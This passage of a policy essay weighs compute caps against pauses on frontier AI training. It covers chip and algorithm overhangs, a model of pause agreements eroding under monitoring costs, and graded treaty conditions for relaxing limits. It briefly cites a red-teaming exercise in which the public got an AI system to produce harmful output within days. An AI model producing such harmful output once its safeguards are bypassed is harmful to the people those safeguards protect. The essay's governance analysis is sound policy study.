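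Under a cap, developers would use better methods as they found them, so fewer unused methods would build up than during a pause. Society would also have some time to adapt to the resulting models. But when the cap ended, developers could increase the size of training runs by about as much as after a pause of the same length, and they could apply the methods that had built up because they work best in large runs.

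Some plans would build up chips on purpose. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal would hold back software while the world's stock of compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

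| If the deal collapses in | Growth in compute | Speedup | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 5 × 5 = 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 600 | Less than a day |

Plan A would also build up a stock of unused algorithms. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

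How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Forethought notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add little to the risk. If that risk were 10 percent, partly because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the stored chips could raise it a lot.

### How stored compute could break an agreement

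Stored compute could also end a pause sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After a year of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither country's AI has improved. The leading country has less and less time to notice and respond, so it needs closer monitoring, which costs more.

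At some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months:

| Change to the main example | Months until the agreement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
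| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

Gan chose the values that each country places on survival and control, so these figures are not forecasts. Their direction is more believable than the dates, and it should also hold for a cap, because a secret run above the limit would get quicker as chips accumulate and methods improve.

This problem was less serious for the 150-kiloton cap, because a 300-kiloton Soviet test in 1985 would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage within months, however much it had prepared.

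### Limiting chips and research as well

One response is to limit the build-up of chips itself. Forethought leans toward stopping the construction of new data centers and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If this proved a mistake, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies already depended on. The drawback is that large models whose reasoning people can read may be a safer source of added ability than smaller, more opaque ones. Forethought is unsure which approach is better overall.

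Limiting chips might also slow the discovery of better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, assuming that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to these algorithms. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. In one illustrative forecast, slower compute growth delays the date when AI can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. Those dates already look too late, given how fast AI has improved since. The proportional slowdown is the more useful result, but it depends on an assumption that rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

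If rapid research progress requires more chips, a limit on chips also slows research, leaving fewer chips and fewer research advances to put to use when the limit ends. If researchers can make rapid progress with the chips they already have, governments would have to restrict research as well, as MIRI proposes.

Continuing without a limit would also create an overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that once a company finishes training a powerful model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of that model.

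### Raising a cap in steps

One clear advantage of a cap is that governments can end it by raising it a little at a time. Finke envisages a series of increases, each depending on some condition, until the limit is so high that the agreement has in effect ended. For example, if governments doubled MIRI's cap every six months, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in five years. Companies would probably use each increase immediately, but each one would be small.

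A pause has no limit that governments can raise gradually, so it tends to end all at once unless they replace it with something else, such as a cap that they then raise. Carlsmith warns against imagining a single pause after which the "dam breaks" and the race resumes unchanged. He prefers a lasting system that approves each new level of AI when it is safe enough. He also doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, since a new government might pull out and research is hard to police.

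Parties can raise a cap in steps only while they still want a limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the agreements Finke reviews, capped the size of warships and their guns, and it ended entirely after Japan gave notice. New START capped American and Russian strategic weapons, was extended once, and then expired. Neither cap rose gradually before it ended. If an AI agreement, whether a cap or a pause, collapsed like this, the stored chips would be available at once.

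### When to relax the limit

None of the treaties in Finke's survey sets out conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and it could end. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. Finke therefore grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they are met, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether they have worked before:

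| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
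| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agreeing on the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important of these, followed by sovereignty. Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is difficult to define. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several succeeded on all ten within five days. A government relying on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

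Because nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends a fixed first period of five years with the limit already in force. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the member countries would have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

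A limit that expires gives the members time to learn, but it also gives developers a date to prepare for. Finke acknowledges that companies could prepare for the expiry in advance, and that the rules might have to cover those preparations. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Members that failed to agree would then have to choose between extending the limit and letting developers use all of that added compute.

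A country could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a case in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the compute limit and starts building a data center. Members need to be free to respond before the data center is finished. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale center is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. New START required three months' notice, and its predecessor required six.

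The calculation assumes a cap high enough that reaching it takes a large data center. About 170 H100s could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in four months, and an outsider could probably install that many in an existing building within weeks. Finke notes that construction times could fall if the limit applied to smaller facilities, so a lower cap would need a shorter notice period or better warning of what outsiders were building.
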